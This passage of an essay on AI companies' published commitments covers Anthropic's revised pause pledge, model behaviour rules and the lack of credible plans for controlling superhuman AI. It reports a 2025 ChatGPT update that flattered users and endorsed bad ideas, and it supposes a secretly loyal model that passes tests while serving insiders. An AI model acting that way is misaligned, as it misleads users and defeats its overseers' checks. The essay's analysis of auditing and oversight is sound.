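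The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of its rivals. Its narrower replacement was to delay development while it believed it had a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also began publishing the regular risk reports that METR has reviewed.

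Kaplan's argument has some force. In most models of an AI race, a careful company that stops alone gives up its influence and leaves the danger in place. But any company in a race can make the same argument, and the 2023 promise was valuable because it ruled that argument out. Rivals and governments that believed the promise learned in 2026 that it had lasted only until keeping it became a disadvantage.

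Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy, and Kaplan publicly explained the company's reasons for the changes. OpenAI, by contrast, left its promise to help a rival out of its new principles without comment. SB 53 now requires the same openness about changes to safety frameworks, but no equivalent duty covers changes to a charter, a mission or a chief executive's pledge.

Amodei's pledge is Anthropic's strongest promise, but it has the least legal force. California can enforce the safety framework and shareholders can sue over the prospectus, but an investor who sued over the pledge would have to prove that the company lacked the confidence it claimed. The pledge came nine days after Anthropic reported that it had met its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress, so it will be tested soon. Anthropic could make that test fairer by publishing, before each large training run,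 what evidence would make it wait.

### Rules for how models behave

A company's goals include whom its AI is meant to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic have been much more specific about this in their rules for models than in their mission statements. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since May 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. In these documents, the companies explain whose instructions a model should follow, what it should refuse, and how it should handle political and moral disagreements.

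Outsiders can check compliance with these rules better than with any other published goal, because millions of people use the models. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company had missed the problem before release and admitted that its testers had not specifically looked for it.

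Researchers can search for breaches more systematically. In October 2025, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, wrote situations in which two reasonable principles conflict and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' answers diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases, and many of the disagreements came from rules that were contradictory or ambiguous. When the team had AI models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the judges often disagreed. A long list of principles can therefore look precise but be too ambiguous to settle whether a model has broken it.

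The larger difficulty is that outsiders can test only the models that companies release. A company need not apply its published rules to a model that only its staff use, and a secretly loyal model would pass ordinary tests even if outsiders could run them.

Those gaps matter most for the rule that Claude must not help anyone, even Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. Customers can check whether the public version refuses such requests from a stranger, but not whether an internal version would refuse an executive with the authority to retrain it. An auditor could check this by running the same requests on the internal models and comparing the refusals, and the company could publish the result without revealing anything a rival could copy.

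### Plans for controlling very advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade leading AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. But none of the eight companies got more than a D for what the index calls existential safety, which includes whether a company has published a credible plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The institute concluded that all eight were racing to build such systems without an explicit plan for controlling them.

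The institute's views about AI may have influenced which questions it asked, and the panel had to rely largely on what the companies chose to reveal. A low grade could mean that a company had a good plan but kept it private, had a poor plan, or had none. A duty to publish would at least distinguish the first case from the others.

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to fully self-improving AI that does what people want. It is scaling up its safety work, and it promised to slow or stop if it could not protect a system. This admission is more useful to the public than a reassuring page of principles, because governments can prepare for a problem that a company admits it hasn't solved. In the same post, OpenAI repeated its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it gave no date by which it expected to know how to control one.
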